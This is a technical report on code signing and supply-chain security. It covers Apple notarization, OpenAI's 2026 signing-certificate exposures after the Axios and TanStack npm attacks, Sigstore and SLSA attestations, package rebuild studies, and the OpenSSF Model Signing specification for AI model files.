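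His main concern was attackers who replace a genuine app on its developer's website with an altered copy. Before notarization, these attackers could buy an unused Developer ID on the black market, sign the copy on any Mac and upload it. With notarization, he argued, they would probably need the real developer's certificate and would have to keep the developer from seeing Apple's notice about the submission. If an altered copy still got through, Apple could work out which users had opened it.

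Much of this was speculation about what Apple could do with its data, though Apple's 2024 account of profiles and suspended accounts supports part of it. Johnson soon found that another part was wrong. He had credited notarization with one real benefit, that a thief would need the developer's Apple account as well as the signing key. After Clement's discovery, he realised that anyone with a developer account can notarize an app that somebody else signed. A thief could therefore submit malware signed with Larkfield's key from his own account, and Larkfield would not receive the notice that Oakley was counting on.

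Michael Tsai's blog post *Notarized Mac Malware* (2020) suggested after Shlayer that the real benefit of notarization might be that Apple can search past submissions for related programs and disable them before they spread widely. Shlayer is poor evidence for this, since almost the same program got a new ticket at about the time Apple was revoking the old certificates. The search also depends on somebody recognising which apps are malicious, and in the case of MacSync an outside company found the malware before Apple acted.

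In December 2025, when Jamf published its MacSync findings, Johnson first wrote that he loved to say "I told you so". A week later he partly changed his mind, in a post excerpted in *Notarized Mac App That Downloads Malware* (2025) on Michael Tsai's blog. He wrote that Apple might never have meant notarization mainly to stop attackers who build their own apps. It might have been responding to XcodeGhost, a tampered copy of Apple's programming tools that in 2015 put malware into developers' apps without their knowledge. An honest developer with an infected app would send it to Apple and could learn of the infection from the scan. In 2019 Apple had listed protection against malicious components among notarization's benefits. Johnson now accepted that notarization might improve security somewhat, but he left open whether this justified the burden on developers.

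Even this narrower benefit depends on Apple recognising the malware. One commenter pointed out in 2019 that XcodeGhost got past the App Store's review, which is supposed to be stricter than notarization.

### OpenAI's exposed certificate

The value of a submission record is easier to judge when an honest developer can identify its own submissions, as OpenAI could in spring 2026.

On 31 March, attackers published malicious versions of Axios, a library that many JavaScript programs use to send web requests. The Hacker News (2026) attributes the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean hacking group. The group had deceived Axios's lead maintainer with a fake web conference, according to CPO Magazine, and the malicious packages were online for three hours. In that time, an automated workflow at OpenAI downloaded and ran one of them.

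OpenAI used the workflow to sign its Mac apps. According to *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (OpenAI, 2026), the workflow had access to the signing certificate and notarization credentials for ChatGPT Desktop, the coding tools Codex and Codex CLI, and the Atlas browser. The malware could have copied the certificate's private key.

OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, based on when the malware ran, when the workflow loaded the certificate and the order of the steps. It still treated the certificate as stolen. It did not publish the timings, so outsiders can't check its conclusion.

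It blamed a configuration error. The workflow identified a piece of outside code by a label that could later point to different code, instead of by a fixed version, and it set no minimum age for new packages. A one-day minimum would have kept out packages that were online for three hours.

By 10 April, when OpenAI announced the incident, it had released its apps under a new certificate. It had also reviewed every notarization of software signed with the old certificate and found nothing unexpected. It had checked that nobody had altered its published apps, because malicious code in a release process can get into a program before the rightful developer signs it. OpenAI worked with Apple to stop new notarizations under the old certificate, but put off full revocation until 8 May.

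### Why revocation could wait

The makers of Stuxnet needed only a stolen key to sign drivers that Windows would accept. A thief with OpenAI's key would also have needed a notarization ticket from Apple for each new program. Apple could refuse new tickets without revoking the certificate, so OpenAI's existing apps, which already had tickets, kept working.

| Period in 2026 | Older genuine OpenAI app | New fake app signed with OpenAI's old key | New fake app signed under another developer's name |
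|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March until Apple blocked new tickets | Opens | Opens if Apple's scan passes it | Opens if Apple's scan passes it |
| From the block (in place by 10 April) to 8 May | Opens | Blocked unless the user overrides Gatekeeper | Opens if Apple's scan passes it |
| After 8 May | macOS blocks new downloads and launches | Blocked | Opens if Apple's scan passes it |

During the period in the first row, the key was exposed and nothing yet prevented a thief from using it. OpenAI relied on the record of notarization submissions for that period. If a thief had notarized a fake ChatGPT app, the submission should have appeared in the review, and Apple could have revoked the app's ticket.

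Given Johnson's discovery, if OpenAI had reviewed only submissions from its own account, it would have missed a thief who used another one. OpenAI described its review as covering all software signed with the old certificate, and Apple's documentation likewise describes a record of software distributed under a developer's signing key. The block also had to apply to both the certificate and OpenAI's account, and OpenAI described it that way.

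OpenAI warned that immediate revocation could cause macOS to block new downloads and first launches of genuine apps signed with the old certificate. During the four weeks between the announcement and the deadline, people could update from inside the apps they already had. The certificate remained valid for 38 days after the exposure, whereas a public CA must act within 24 hours of receiving evidence that a key was stolen. OpenAI had no evidence of theft, but a delay that long would have been much harder to defend without the block on new tickets.

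### What a thief could still have done

OpenAI acknowledged that a user could override Gatekeeper and open a fake app. This is a risk with a product as popular as ChatGPT, because people who distribute Mac malware already coach victims through unusual steps. The MacSync and CrashStealer downloads both included instructions to right-click the app and choose Open, a well-known way past Gatekeeper, though neither app needed it.

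A thief could also have copied CrashStealer's method by using a notarized app in another developer's name to download a program signed with OpenAI's key. Gatekeeper would not have checked the program for a notarization ticket, because the file would have had no quarantine mark. The stolen key would have added little, since CrashStealer ran with only an ad hoc signature, but OpenAI's name might have made security software or an investigator less likely to flag the program.

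The hardened runtime created another possible use for the key. A hardened app accepts libraries signed by its own developer, so a genuine OpenAI app might have loaded a malicious library that a thief had signed as OpenAI. The thief would first have needed a way to put the library on the victim's Mac. Macs running macOS versions that predate the notarization requirement had no second barrier.

OpenAI said it was monitoring for misuse of the certificate and would revoke it sooner if it found any. It reported no malware signed in its name.

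The last column of the table has the same entry in every row because an impostor doesn't need OpenAI's key to make an app that looks like ChatGPT. The impostor can notarize the app under any Developer ID they control, as the makers of Werkbit did with their fake meeting tool. Neither the block on tickets nor the revocation would affect such an app. OpenAI advised people to get its apps only through in-app updates or from its own website.

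### Genuine apps in the trash

Many users missed the deadline. After the revocation, according to heise online's *Alleged malware*, macOS blocked older copies of ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas, displayed a warning that they contained malware, and moved them to the trash. heise's editors saw this happen with Atlas. AppleInsider found similar complaints from users around the world and told them that nothing was wrong with ChatGPT and they could reinstall it.

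The warning was false, because these were OpenAI's own apps, unaltered, and Apple had scanned them before release. OpenAI had revoked the certificate because somebody might have copied the key. That was a reason to distrust new programs signed with the key, but it didn't show that the existing apps were harmful. macOS gave users a malware warning in both cases.

A few days later OpenAI had to start again. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026) describes malware that reached two employees' computers through another open-source library. The attackers stole a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories that also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's Mac, Windows and iOS apps. OpenAI had been introducing stricter controls since the Axios attack, but the two computers did not have them yet.

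OpenAI found no misuse of the certificates, but this time it did not argue that they were unlikely to have been stolen. It again reviewed past notarizations, had new ones blocked and delayed revoking the certificates, now until 12 June, so that Mac users could update.

The Windows keys were exposed too, and ordinary Windows programs don't need a ticket that Microsoft could refuse. Until the CA revoked the certificate, a thief could have signed new programs that Windows would show as OpenAI's. Only SmartScreen and antivirus software would have stood in the way. OpenAI told Windows users they didn't need to do anything. It didn't explain why, but the CA could have dated the revocation so that the timestamped copies people already had would keep working.

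## Sigstore: signing with a login instead of a stored key

OpenAI had to replace its signing certificates twice in the spring of 2026 because malware had reached places where the company kept the private keys. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes the need to store a key. The signer logs in to an ordinary account, uses a new key once and discards it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, backs the project. Sigstore's free public service has run since early 2021, and the project's community declared it ready for production use in 2022.

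Signing with a login removes the risk of a stolen long-term key, but an attacker can still gain access to the login. OpenAI's second incident began with TanStack, an open-source project that relied on this kind of login for its releases.

### One signing event

Suppose one of Larkfield's developers signs PhotoSort at 14:00. She runs Cosign, Sigstore's signing program. Sigstore's *Overview* and Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* describe what happens next:

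1. Cosign generates a key pair in the computer's memory.
2. The developer logs in with an identity provider such as Google or GitHub. The provider returns a token, a short signed statement that she controls the address dev@larkfield.example.
3. Cosign sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. It also signs the name in the token with the private key, which proves that it holds the key.
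4. Fulcio checks both signatures and issues a certificate that ties the public key to the address. It also enters the certificate in a public log.
5. Cosign signs PhotoSort with the private key.
6. Cosign sends PhotoSort's hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a second public log. Rekor returns a signed record that it received them at 14:01.
7. Cosign discards the private key.

The certificate is valid for ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*. Rekor's record serves as a trusted timestamp, so PhotoSort's signature stays valid after the certificate expires. If a thief had copied the key from memory and used it at 14:30, Rekor would have recorded a time after the certificate expired, and the check would fail.

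An automated release works the same way, except that nobody types a password. Many open-source projects build and publish their software with GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's scripts (called workflows) on GitHub's machines. For these releases, GitHub is the identity provider, and the certificate names the project's repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag the workflow ran from.

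Fulcio verifies only that somebody can log in as dev@larkfield.example, whereas Microsoft's Artifact Signing tries to verify that Larkfield is a real firm before issuing a 72-hour certificate. A criminal can therefore get a genuine Fulcio certificate with just an email account, without a stolen identity.

### The user has to name the signer

To verify PhotoSort, a user's client program checks that:

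- the signature matches the file and the public key in the certificate;
- Fulcio issued the certificate and entered it in the certificate log;
- Rekor recorded the signature during the certificate's ten minutes;
- the certificate names the identity and the identity provider that the user expects.

The client can make most of these checks by itself, but the user has to specify the identity they expect. Suppose a criminal registers photosort-team@mail.example and signs a password stealer with it. The file passes every check except the comparison of identities. If the user has set the client to accept any identity, it will report success, which means only that the holder of some account signed the file.

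Sigstore's blog gives a worked example with the Java library ristretto. The user specifies GitHub Actions as the expected identity provider and a workflow in the project's own repository as the expected signer. Cosign then fetches Sigstore's current public keys and reports "Verified OK". Anyone can set up a separate Sigstore service, so the user also has to decide which one to trust. Five keyholders from different organisations guard the public service's top-level keys, and changing those keys requires three of them.

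The user must learn the right identity from somewhere. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* recommends that projects publish it in a prominent place that only trusted people can edit. The Python Software Foundation publishes a table listing the release manager's email address and identity provider for each signed version of Python. An attacker who could edit the table could insert their own address, so this check depends on the website's security, just as a hash posted next to a download does.

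It also matters how specific the user's identity requirement is. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested a rule that raises an alert whenever the name in a package's certificate changes. Of 165 packages with at least two releases signed this way, 125 (75.8%) set off an alert, largely because the certificate includes the branch or tag, and many projects use a new tag for each release. Ignoring the branch and tag cut the number to 23. Santos-Grueiro recommends requiring the same repository and workflow file but accepting any tag.

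### What the public logs add

If a thief gets into the developer's email account, Fulcio will give him a certificate in her name. But clients must reject any certificate missing from the certificate log and any signature missing from Rekor, so the thief can't get a signature accepted without leaving a public record. If Larkfield watches the logs for its own address, it will see a signature that nobody at the firm made.

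Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree to keep the log's operators from quietly deleting one later. With four entries A, B, C and D, it hashes each one, then hashes the results for A and B together and those for C and D together. It then hashes those two results together to get a single root, which it signs. To prove that B is in the log, Rekor supplies the hash of A and the combined hash of C and D, which anyone can use with B to recompute the root. The proof stays short as the log grows, needing about 23 hashes for six million entries.

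Changing or removing an old entry would change the root. A monitor that kept last week's root can therefore check that the current tree only adds to the old one. Monitors also compare roots with each other, in case Rekor shows different people different versions of the log.

Sigstore's *Threat Model* works through what an attacker could do after taking over each part of the system:

| What the attacker controls | What he can do | What could expose him |
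|---|---|---|
| One login account | Sign anything that users trust that account to sign | Log entries the account's owner does not recognise |
| An identity provider | Sign as any of the provider's users | Log entries those users do not recognise |
| Fulcio | Sign in anyone's name | Log entries the named people do not recognise |
| Rekor | Make late signatures look timely, or deny that genuine ones exist | Monitors, if he deletes entries or shows people different logs |

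Most of these protections depend on somebody checking the logs. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, users must watch for certificates issued in their names, because Fulcio does not monitor the certificate log. Sigstore provides a free tool that searches Rekor for a given identity, but a two-person firm still has to set it up, read the alerts and remember which releases it made.

Finding a bad signature doesn't cancel it either. Fulcio's certificates are short-lived to avoid the need for revocation, and a signature the thief made during the certificate's ten minutes remains mathematically valid. Larkfield would have to recover its account and persuade users to block the file. Sigstore leaves such blocklists to whoever writes the verification policy.

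### The 2022 paper

Sigstore's designers presented it at an academic security conference in the paper *Sigstore* (2022). They argued that signing was a promising defence against many attacks on the software supply chain, but that few projects had adopted it. To make signing easy enough for everyone, they combined logins through existing accounts, single-use keys and public logs. They counted more than 2.2 million signatures, including those on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in data centres.

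By the time the paper came out, nine months after its first draft, the Rekor log had grown from two million entries to six million, according to Sigstore's blog. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites 46 million signatures within 13 months of a public release that it dates to 2021. That is hard to reconcile with six million entries in late 2022, unless the 13 months began with the production launch that year.

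These figures all count signatures made. They support the claim that Sigstore made signing easier, but a signature gives no protection until someone checks it, as Sigstore's documentation stresses.

### Adoption in npm and PyPI

Most JavaScript developers get their libraries from the public registry npm, and most Python developers get theirs from PyPI. Both registries support "trusted publishing", in which a project registers one of its automated workflows as a publisher. The workflow logs in with a token from GitHub or a similar service, so the project doesn't have to store a password for the registry. The workflow can also use its login to obtain a Fulcio certificate and sign an attestation, which npm calls "provenance", that records which repository and workflow produced the package.

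Estimates of how many packages have attestations differ widely. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) checked the latest release of packages in npm, PyPI and the main Rust and Ruby registries. Between 2.0% and 6.6% had attestations or similar publishing records, depending on the registry. In Santos-Grueiro's samples, 43% of npm packages and 40% of PyPI packages had at least one release with a Sigstore-signed attestation.

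The gap comes mainly from which packages they counted. Santos-Grueiro included only packages with at least four releases since April 2024, which excludes the many abandoned ones. Within that group, 51.4% of popular npm packages had provenance, compared with 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. So a typical package in the registry has no attestation, but about half of popular, actively maintained npm packages do.

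### When an attestation goes missing

A missing attestation, like a missing signature, is weak evidence of tampering by itself. It is stronger evidence when the package's earlier releases had attestations. Somebody who steals a maintainer's npm password can upload a release directly, without using the project's workflow, and that release may lack an attestation.

In November 2025 pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages, added an optional rule based on this idea. With the rule on, pnpm refuses to install a release if the evidence of how it was published is weaker than for an earlier release. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 12 attacks with stolen credentials, which included 41 malicious releases, and found that the rule would have flagged 17 of the releases. All 17 were from packages with earlier evidence, and they include both malicious Axios releases that led to OpenAI's first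 certificate replacement.

The attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past the rule by adding evidence of their own. The rule checks what kind of evidence a release has but not whose name is on that evidence, so in most of these cases an attestation from the attacker's own repository would have been enough.

The rule also blocks legitimate software. With it turned on, pnpm failed to install the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded packages and 76 of 997 recently updated ones. A single release of semver, a library for comparing version numbers, caused 14 of the 16 failures. A maintainer published that release by hand in 2023 to fix a security flaw in an older version, and pnpm rejects it as a "possible package takeover".

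Waiting a day before installing any new release would have worked better against these attacks. It would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. But waiting also delays urgent security fixes, and it works only if someone else discovers the malware in the meantime.

### Whether developers check

npm does have a command for verifying attestations, `npm audit signatures`, which npm's *Viewing package provenance* explains. The developer has to run it separately. The wallet maker Ledger warns its developers that by the time they run it, the package's installation scripts have already run, so malware in those scripts would have had its chance. In Ledger's sample output, the command verifies npm's own signatures on 1,267 packages and attestations on 74.

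Kalu and colleagues interviewed 17 security practitioners, 13 of them from organisations that used Sigstore. Ease of use was the advantage they mentioned most often, and one participant said signing and verifying each took one command. Their main complaints were about limits on the number of signatures, poor documentation and the public log, Rekor, which could reveal details of a company's private software. Eight participants used Rekor, but three were still trying it out. One participant complained about the effort of monitoring the log.

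These were specialists whom the researchers reached largely through professional contacts, so their habits are weak evidence of what ordinary developers do. The researchers tried to test their findings by surveying the Sigstore community, but five months of requests produced only seven usable responses.

*Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026) examines problems recorded in the software repositories of five signing systems. Verification, command-line tools and policy configuration were among the most frequent sources of trouble. Developers who no longer have to manage keys still struggle to set up the checks. These records show where people get stuck when they try to verify software, but they don't cover people who never try.

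Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned on pnpm's rule, which is the closest available figure to a count of users. Of these, 37.1% exempted some releases, most often those of semver. The count excludes private company projects, and users don't specify which identity they expect when they turn on the rule.

### TanStack, 11 May 2026

TanStack makes JavaScript libraries that many web developers use. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC on 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* summarises the project's own account. The attackers got their code into TanStack's release process and used its login, without stealing an npm password or a signing key.

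To get there they crossed three boundaries between less trusted and more trusted parts of the project:

1. **From an outsider's proposal to the project's own automation.** The day before, an attacker had proposed a harmless-looking change to TanStack's code, as anyone may do with an open-source project. One of TanStack's workflows ran the outsider's code with the project's privileges before a maintainer had accepted it.
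2. **From that workflow to the release workflow.** Both used the same cache, a store of files that saves time on later runs. The attacker's code left altered files in it.
3. **From the release workflow to its login.** When maintainers merged some unrelated changes, the release workflow started and loaded the altered files. The attackers' code was now running inside a process that was allowed to log in as TanStack, and it took the login token.

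With the token, the attackers could publish to npm and obtain certificates from Fulcio. The ten-minute limit on certificates did not stop them because they finished in six minutes.

The malware would have passed every check on the verification list above. The files had not changed since signing, the certificates were genuine, and the logs had recorded everything on time. The attestations also correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch, and the token had come from that workflow. Even a user who had specified the exact identity, down to the branch, would have accepted the malware.

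The public log was little help to the project because the entries carried TanStack's usual name. Someone watching the log could have noticed only a sudden surge in their number. Outside researchers discovered the attack within about 20 minutes, and TanStack acknowledged that it could have gone unnoticed for much longer if the malware had not accidentally broken the project's tests.

The malware stole passwords and access keys from the computers that installed it, and tried to publish infected versions of any other packages it could reach. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some under the names of the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath. Besides OpenAI, the victims included Grafana Labs, a monitoring software company that suffered a ransom incident. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the damage was limited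 to its GitHub environment. A week after the TanStack attack, according to VentureBeat (2026), researchers found malware with Sigstore signing built in, so it could publish more infected packages with valid attestations.

The best-known earlier case of this kind is SolarWinds. In 2020 investigators discovered that intruders had altered the company's network-management software during the build, and that SolarWinds had then signed it and sent it to customers as an update. In both cases the harmful code was there before the signature, so it made no difference that SolarWinds signed with an ordinary long-term certificate and TanStack's workflow with a login. The 2022 Sigstore paper mentions SolarWinds in its opening lines as an example of the growing threat, but Sigstore could not have stopped that attack by making signing easier, since SolarWinds was already signing its software.

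### Did the packages meet SLSA Level 3?

According to several reports, the malicious packages had valid attestations at "SLSA Build Level 3". SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework that grades how well a build process protects what it produces. If the reports were right, a fairly ordinary attack succeeded despite the build process's high grade.

SLSA's maintainers replied that npm's provenance reaches only Level 2. At that level, a hosted service runs the build and signs an attestation, a statement of where the package came from. This stops an impostor who uploads a lookalike package, because he can't get an attestation that names the real project's repository. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build can't plant files in a cache that another build uses, influence the environment of a later build, or reach the service's secrets, such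 as the key that signs the attestations.

SLSA's maintainers have an interest in defending their framework, but they are right about the level. The framework explicitly forbids one build from planting files in another build's cache, and TanStack's build service allowed it. The reports seem to have inferred the level from the validity of the signatures, but an attestation can be cryptographically valid whatever the level of the service that produced it.

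They also say that Level 3 isolation would have blocked this attack. That holds for the route the attackers took, because they needed the shared cache to get from the workflow that ran outsiders' code to the one that could publish. The maintainers also count the stolen login token as a breach of the rule on secrets. That claim is more debatable, since TanStack had deliberately allowed its release workflow to obtain such tokens, but the argument about the cache doesn't depend on it.

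Projects on GitHub can currently reach Level 3 by running their builds through a shared workflow that they don't write themselves. Users then have to trust whoever controls that workflow instead of each project's developers. The maintainers acknowledge that this moves trust without removing the need for it.

### What isolation would leave unsolved

TanStack's first mistake was to run an outsider's code with the project's own privileges. SLSA does not cover whether a workflow starts under safe conditions or has more permissions than it needs. Even with perfect isolation between builds, that mistake could have let the attackers steal any credentials the first workflow could reach.

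Isolation also cannot show that the source code is free of malicious changes. If a maintainer accepts one, a Level 3 service will build it and accurately report where it came from. A newer part of SLSA, the Source Track, records how each change entered the project, including whether anybody reviewed it. If users required a record of review, an attacker would also have to get past the reviewers, who can miss things. Users would still need separate evidence about known flaws in the code and about the other packages it depends on.

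SLSA's maintainers suggest monitoring for odd events around a release. Both workflow runs that published malicious TanStack packages failed because the malware broke the tests. An alert for any package published during a failed run would have caught the attack within minutes, but an attacker who avoided breaking the tests would not trigger it.

Nine days before the attack, a maintainer of widely used JavaScript packages argued more generally in Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) that trusted publishing can confirm who published a package but not whether that person meant to. He called provenance "worse than useless" when an attacker has taken over a maintainer's identity, because it makes the malware look credible. The TanStack attack supports his main point. His stronger claim doesn't account for attackers who can't get into the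 release process and whose uploads stand out because they lack provenance, as 17 of the 41 releases in Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction did.

Even so, attackers now often get into projects' own trusted workflows and publish malware through them. Santos-Grueiro's census of npm malware up to September 2026 includes 119 malicious versions of 46 packages that attackers published this way. TanStack's 84 versions of 42 packages could account for most of these.

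The blogger proposed requiring a second maintainer to approve each release of the most popular packages. npm now offers something similar, called staged publishing, in which someone approves a release with a second login factor. If TanStack had required this for every release, the stolen token alone should not have been enough to publish. But a project that requires approval for every release has to give up fully automatic releases.

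### Rebuilding the package

SLSA's maintainers also recommend having an independent party build the package from the public source code on its own machines and compare the result with the published file. This defence doesn't rely on the publisher's build process. In the TanStack case, a clean rebuild would not have contained the malware, so it would have differed from the published file.

But legitimate packages often differ from their rebuilds too. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages automatically, using only public information. They counted a rebuild as a match if it differed from the published file only in things that don't affect how the program runs, such as documentation or timestamps. The table gives their results for packages without attestations. Multiplying the completion rate by the match rate gives the share of all attempts that ended in a match.

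| Registry | Rebuilds completed | Completed rebuilds that matched | Matches among all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI (Python) | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

These figures are somewhat too favorable because they exclude packages with no link to public source code, which made up 15% to 42% of each registry.

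npm packages with attestations did better, with matches in about 53% of attempts. An attestation names the version of the source code that the workflow started from, which ought to make rebuilding easier. But when the researchers rebuilt the same npm packages without using that information, the share fell by only 1.5 percentage points. Projects that adopt attestations mostly do better because they have tidier build processes to begin with. Some attestations even point to the wrong version of the source, because the workflow changed the code after it started.

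A match is strong evidence that nobody tampered with the build, though the source may still contain malicious code. A mismatch is much weaker evidence of tampering, because 26.8% of the completed rebuilds of npm packages with attestations did not match, and presumably almost none of those packages had been tampered with. If tampering always causes a mismatch, a mismatch multiplies the odds of tampering by 1 ÷ 0.268, or about 3.7. For a user who initially put the chance of tampering at one in 10,000, a mismatch raises it to about one in 2,700.

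Projects could make mismatches more informative by recording the exact versions of their build tools. Differences between those versions were the most common cause of mismatches the researchers identified. In the Python package tidesurf, for example, the published file and the rebuild contained different generated code because the project had used version 3.2.3 of the tool Cython and the researchers' system had installed 3.2.6.

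## OpenSSF Model Signing: how AI model files are signed

Users also download AI models, but they have fewer ways to check them than to check ordinary software packages. They usually can't rebuild a model from its source, because few developers publish their training data, and retraining would be expensive and produce a slightly different model. Reading the files doesn't help much either, since they consist mostly of numbers, often billions of them. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a specification from the foundation that backs Sigstore, lets users check that a model's files are the ones a particular publisher signed. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues announced it in June 2025 in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, on behalf of engineers at Google, NVIDIA, the AI security company HiddenLayer and others.

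### What a released model contains

Suppose Larkfield trains a small model that writes captions for the photographs in PhotoSort, and publishes it as four files:

- `weights-1.safetensors` and `weights-2.safetensors` contain the model weights, the numbers learned in training.
- `config.json` describes the model's structure, such as how many layers it has.
- `tokenizer.json` lists the pieces of text the model works with and gives each piece a number.

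Developers of large models split the weights into many files, partly because hosting services limit file sizes. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), the model hub Hugging Face recommends files of about 20 GB and rejects any above 50 GB. Some models also come with program code, and some weight formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain code that runs when the user loads the file.

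Larkfield could sign each file separately, but the signatures would not show that the files belong together. Suppose the number 512 stands for "birthday" in version 1 of the caption model and "beach" in version 2. A download site's operator could combine version 2's weights with version 1's tokenizer. All four signatures would be valid, but photographs of beaches would get captions about birthdays. Red Hat cites this kind of mixing as a reason not to sign model files one by one. Users would also have to fetch and check a separate signature for every file.

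Larkfield could instead pack everything into one archive and sign that. Red Hat objects that any small change would then force the publisher to re-sign and redistribute the whole archive. OMS also needs a new signature after every change, but the publisher redistributes only the changed file and the signature. Keeping the files separate also lets a computer hash many of them at once. A program can hash a file piece by piece, so Red Hat's other objection, that a computer would have to load the whole model into memory to verify the archive, is weak. The official OMS tool reads 1 MB at a time by default.

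### The layers of the signature file

An OMS signature is a separate file that the publisher distributes with the model. It works for any model format, because signing changes nothing in the model's own files. Inside it are four layers:

1. **The manifest** lists the path of every file in the model with the file's hash, normally SHA-256.
2. **The in-toto statement** contains the manifest. In-toto is an open format for attestations, and a label in the statement marks this one as a model signature.
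3. **The envelope** holds the statement together with the digital signature on it. It uses a simple format called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope).
4. **The Sigstore bundle** adds what a user needs to check the signature, such as a certificate. For a signature made through Sigstore, it also includes the entry in the public log.

The signer uses the private key to sign the statement, which is usually tiny compared with the model. According to the official documentation for Sigstore's *model_signing* tool, the tool first verifies the signature on the statement. It then hashes the downloaded files, builds a new manifest and compares it with the signed one. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose members include Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft, recommends OMS in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). According to the paper, a model signature is valid only if every component matches.

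The comparison has to cover the whole manifest, including the file names. A note in the project's code, *Add in-toto format with hashes of files as subjects*, warns about programs that check only whether each file's hash appears somewhere in the list. Such a program would miss a deleted file, a renamed file or two files whose names had been swapped. For example, if someone who had taken over Larkfield's web server swapped the names of the two weight files, both hashes would still be in the list.

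### What each signing method says about the signer

OMS accepts almost any kind of key, so two models with valid OMS signatures can offer very different evidence about who signed them.

| Signing method | What a successful check shows about the signer |
|---|---|
| Bare key | The signer had this key. The user must find out elsewhere whose key it is. |
| Self-signed certificate | The same as a bare key. The certificate contains a name, but the signer chose it. |
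| Certificate from a CA | The signer had a key that the CA tied to a name. The CA may be public or a company's own. |
| Sigstore, personal login | The signer could log in to a particular account, such as an email address. |
| Sigstore, automated login | The signature came from a particular workflow or cloud service account. |

Publishers can also keep a key in a hardware device, an option that Sigstore's *model_signing.signing* lists under the device standard PKCS #11. Users learn nothing more about the key's owner when a publisher does this.

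The tool signs through Sigstore unless the publisher chooses another method. Verification has no default, and the user has to name the expected signer. IBM signs its Granite models and tells users to expect the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's own login service.

NVIDIA signs its models with a certificate. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the certificate from NVIDIA's model catalogue, the same service that supplies the models. A first-time user's check is therefore only as secure as that service, though a user who had already saved the certificate would notice if it were replaced.

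### One change at a time

Larkfield signs its four files, so the manifest has four entries. The table shows what the official tool does with its default settings when someone changes the download after signing.

| Change after signing | Signature on the manifest | Comparison with the files | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Valid | All four match | Passes |
| One bit flipped in `weights-1.safetensors` | Valid | One hash differs | Fails |
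| `config.json` deleted | Valid | A listed file is missing | Fails |
| `settings.json` added | Valid | A file is not on the list | Fails |
| One bit flipped, and the manifest corrected to match | Invalid | Not reached | Fails |

The check fails however small the change is. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number in a format called bfloat16. If a weight is 0.5, flipping its last bit changes it to about 0.504, which would probably have no visible effect on the captions. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10^38, which could ruin them. Both changes make the check fail, and the user can't tell from the failure which one occurred or whether the cause was an attack or a damaged download.

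Red Hat engineers signed the two-billion-weight version of IBM's Granite 3.2 model, verified it, then deleted `config.json` and verified it again. The second time, the tool reported "Signature mismatch". Later versions explain the cause of a mismatch in more detail, according to Sigstore's release notes, *Releases*.

An added file, such as an extra settings file, could change how the model behaves even if all the signed files are intact, because some programs that load models look for optional files by name and use any they find. Since version 1.1, the tool has had an option, `--ignore-unsigned-files`, to accept added files. With that option on, the result in the fourth row of the table would be a pass. NVIDIA, which also uses OMS to sign "skills" (folders of instructions for AI agents), advises strict checking for production releases unless there is a documented reason to allow unsigned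 files.

Strict checking is a problem for users who need only part of a model. Hubs often offer the same weights in several formats. According to CoSAI, one advantage of separate hashes is that users can verify only the files they need. But a plain check of the whole signature treats the files they didn't download as missing.

### Files outside the signature

By default the tool leaves out only Git-related files: `.git`, `.gitattributes`, `.github` and `.gitignore`. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the publisher can also exclude files that don't affect the model's behaviour or won't be distributed with it, such as `README.md`.

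The tool doesn't check whether an excluded file is harmless. Since version 1.1, the signature has recorded which files the publisher excluded, and the tool skips them automatically during verification. If Larkfield carelessly excluded `config.json`, anyone could rewrite that file and users would still see "Verification succeeded". An attacker can't add exclusions, because the list is part of what Larkfield signed, but a careful user still has to read that list as well as the result.

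The tool also ignores everything outside the model's folder. By default, it stops with an error if it finds a symbolic link, a shortcut that can point to a file elsewhere. Users can override this, and NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells users of NIM, its software for running models, to do so. The signature also doesn't cover the programs that load and run the model, or any instructions that an application gives the model later.

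### Versions since April 2025

The tool's first stable version, 1.0, came out in April 2025. By then some early adopters were already using an experimental signature format in production. NVIDIA was probably among them, since it began signing in March. Version 1.0 could not read signatures in that format, so version 1.0.1 restored support for it and deliberately reproduced its bugs.

Version 1.0.1 also fixed a more serious fault. When verification failed, the command-line program in version 1.0 went on to report that it had passed, and returned the code that signals success to other software. An automated system that relied on that code would have accepted an altered model. The signature format and the cryptography were sound.

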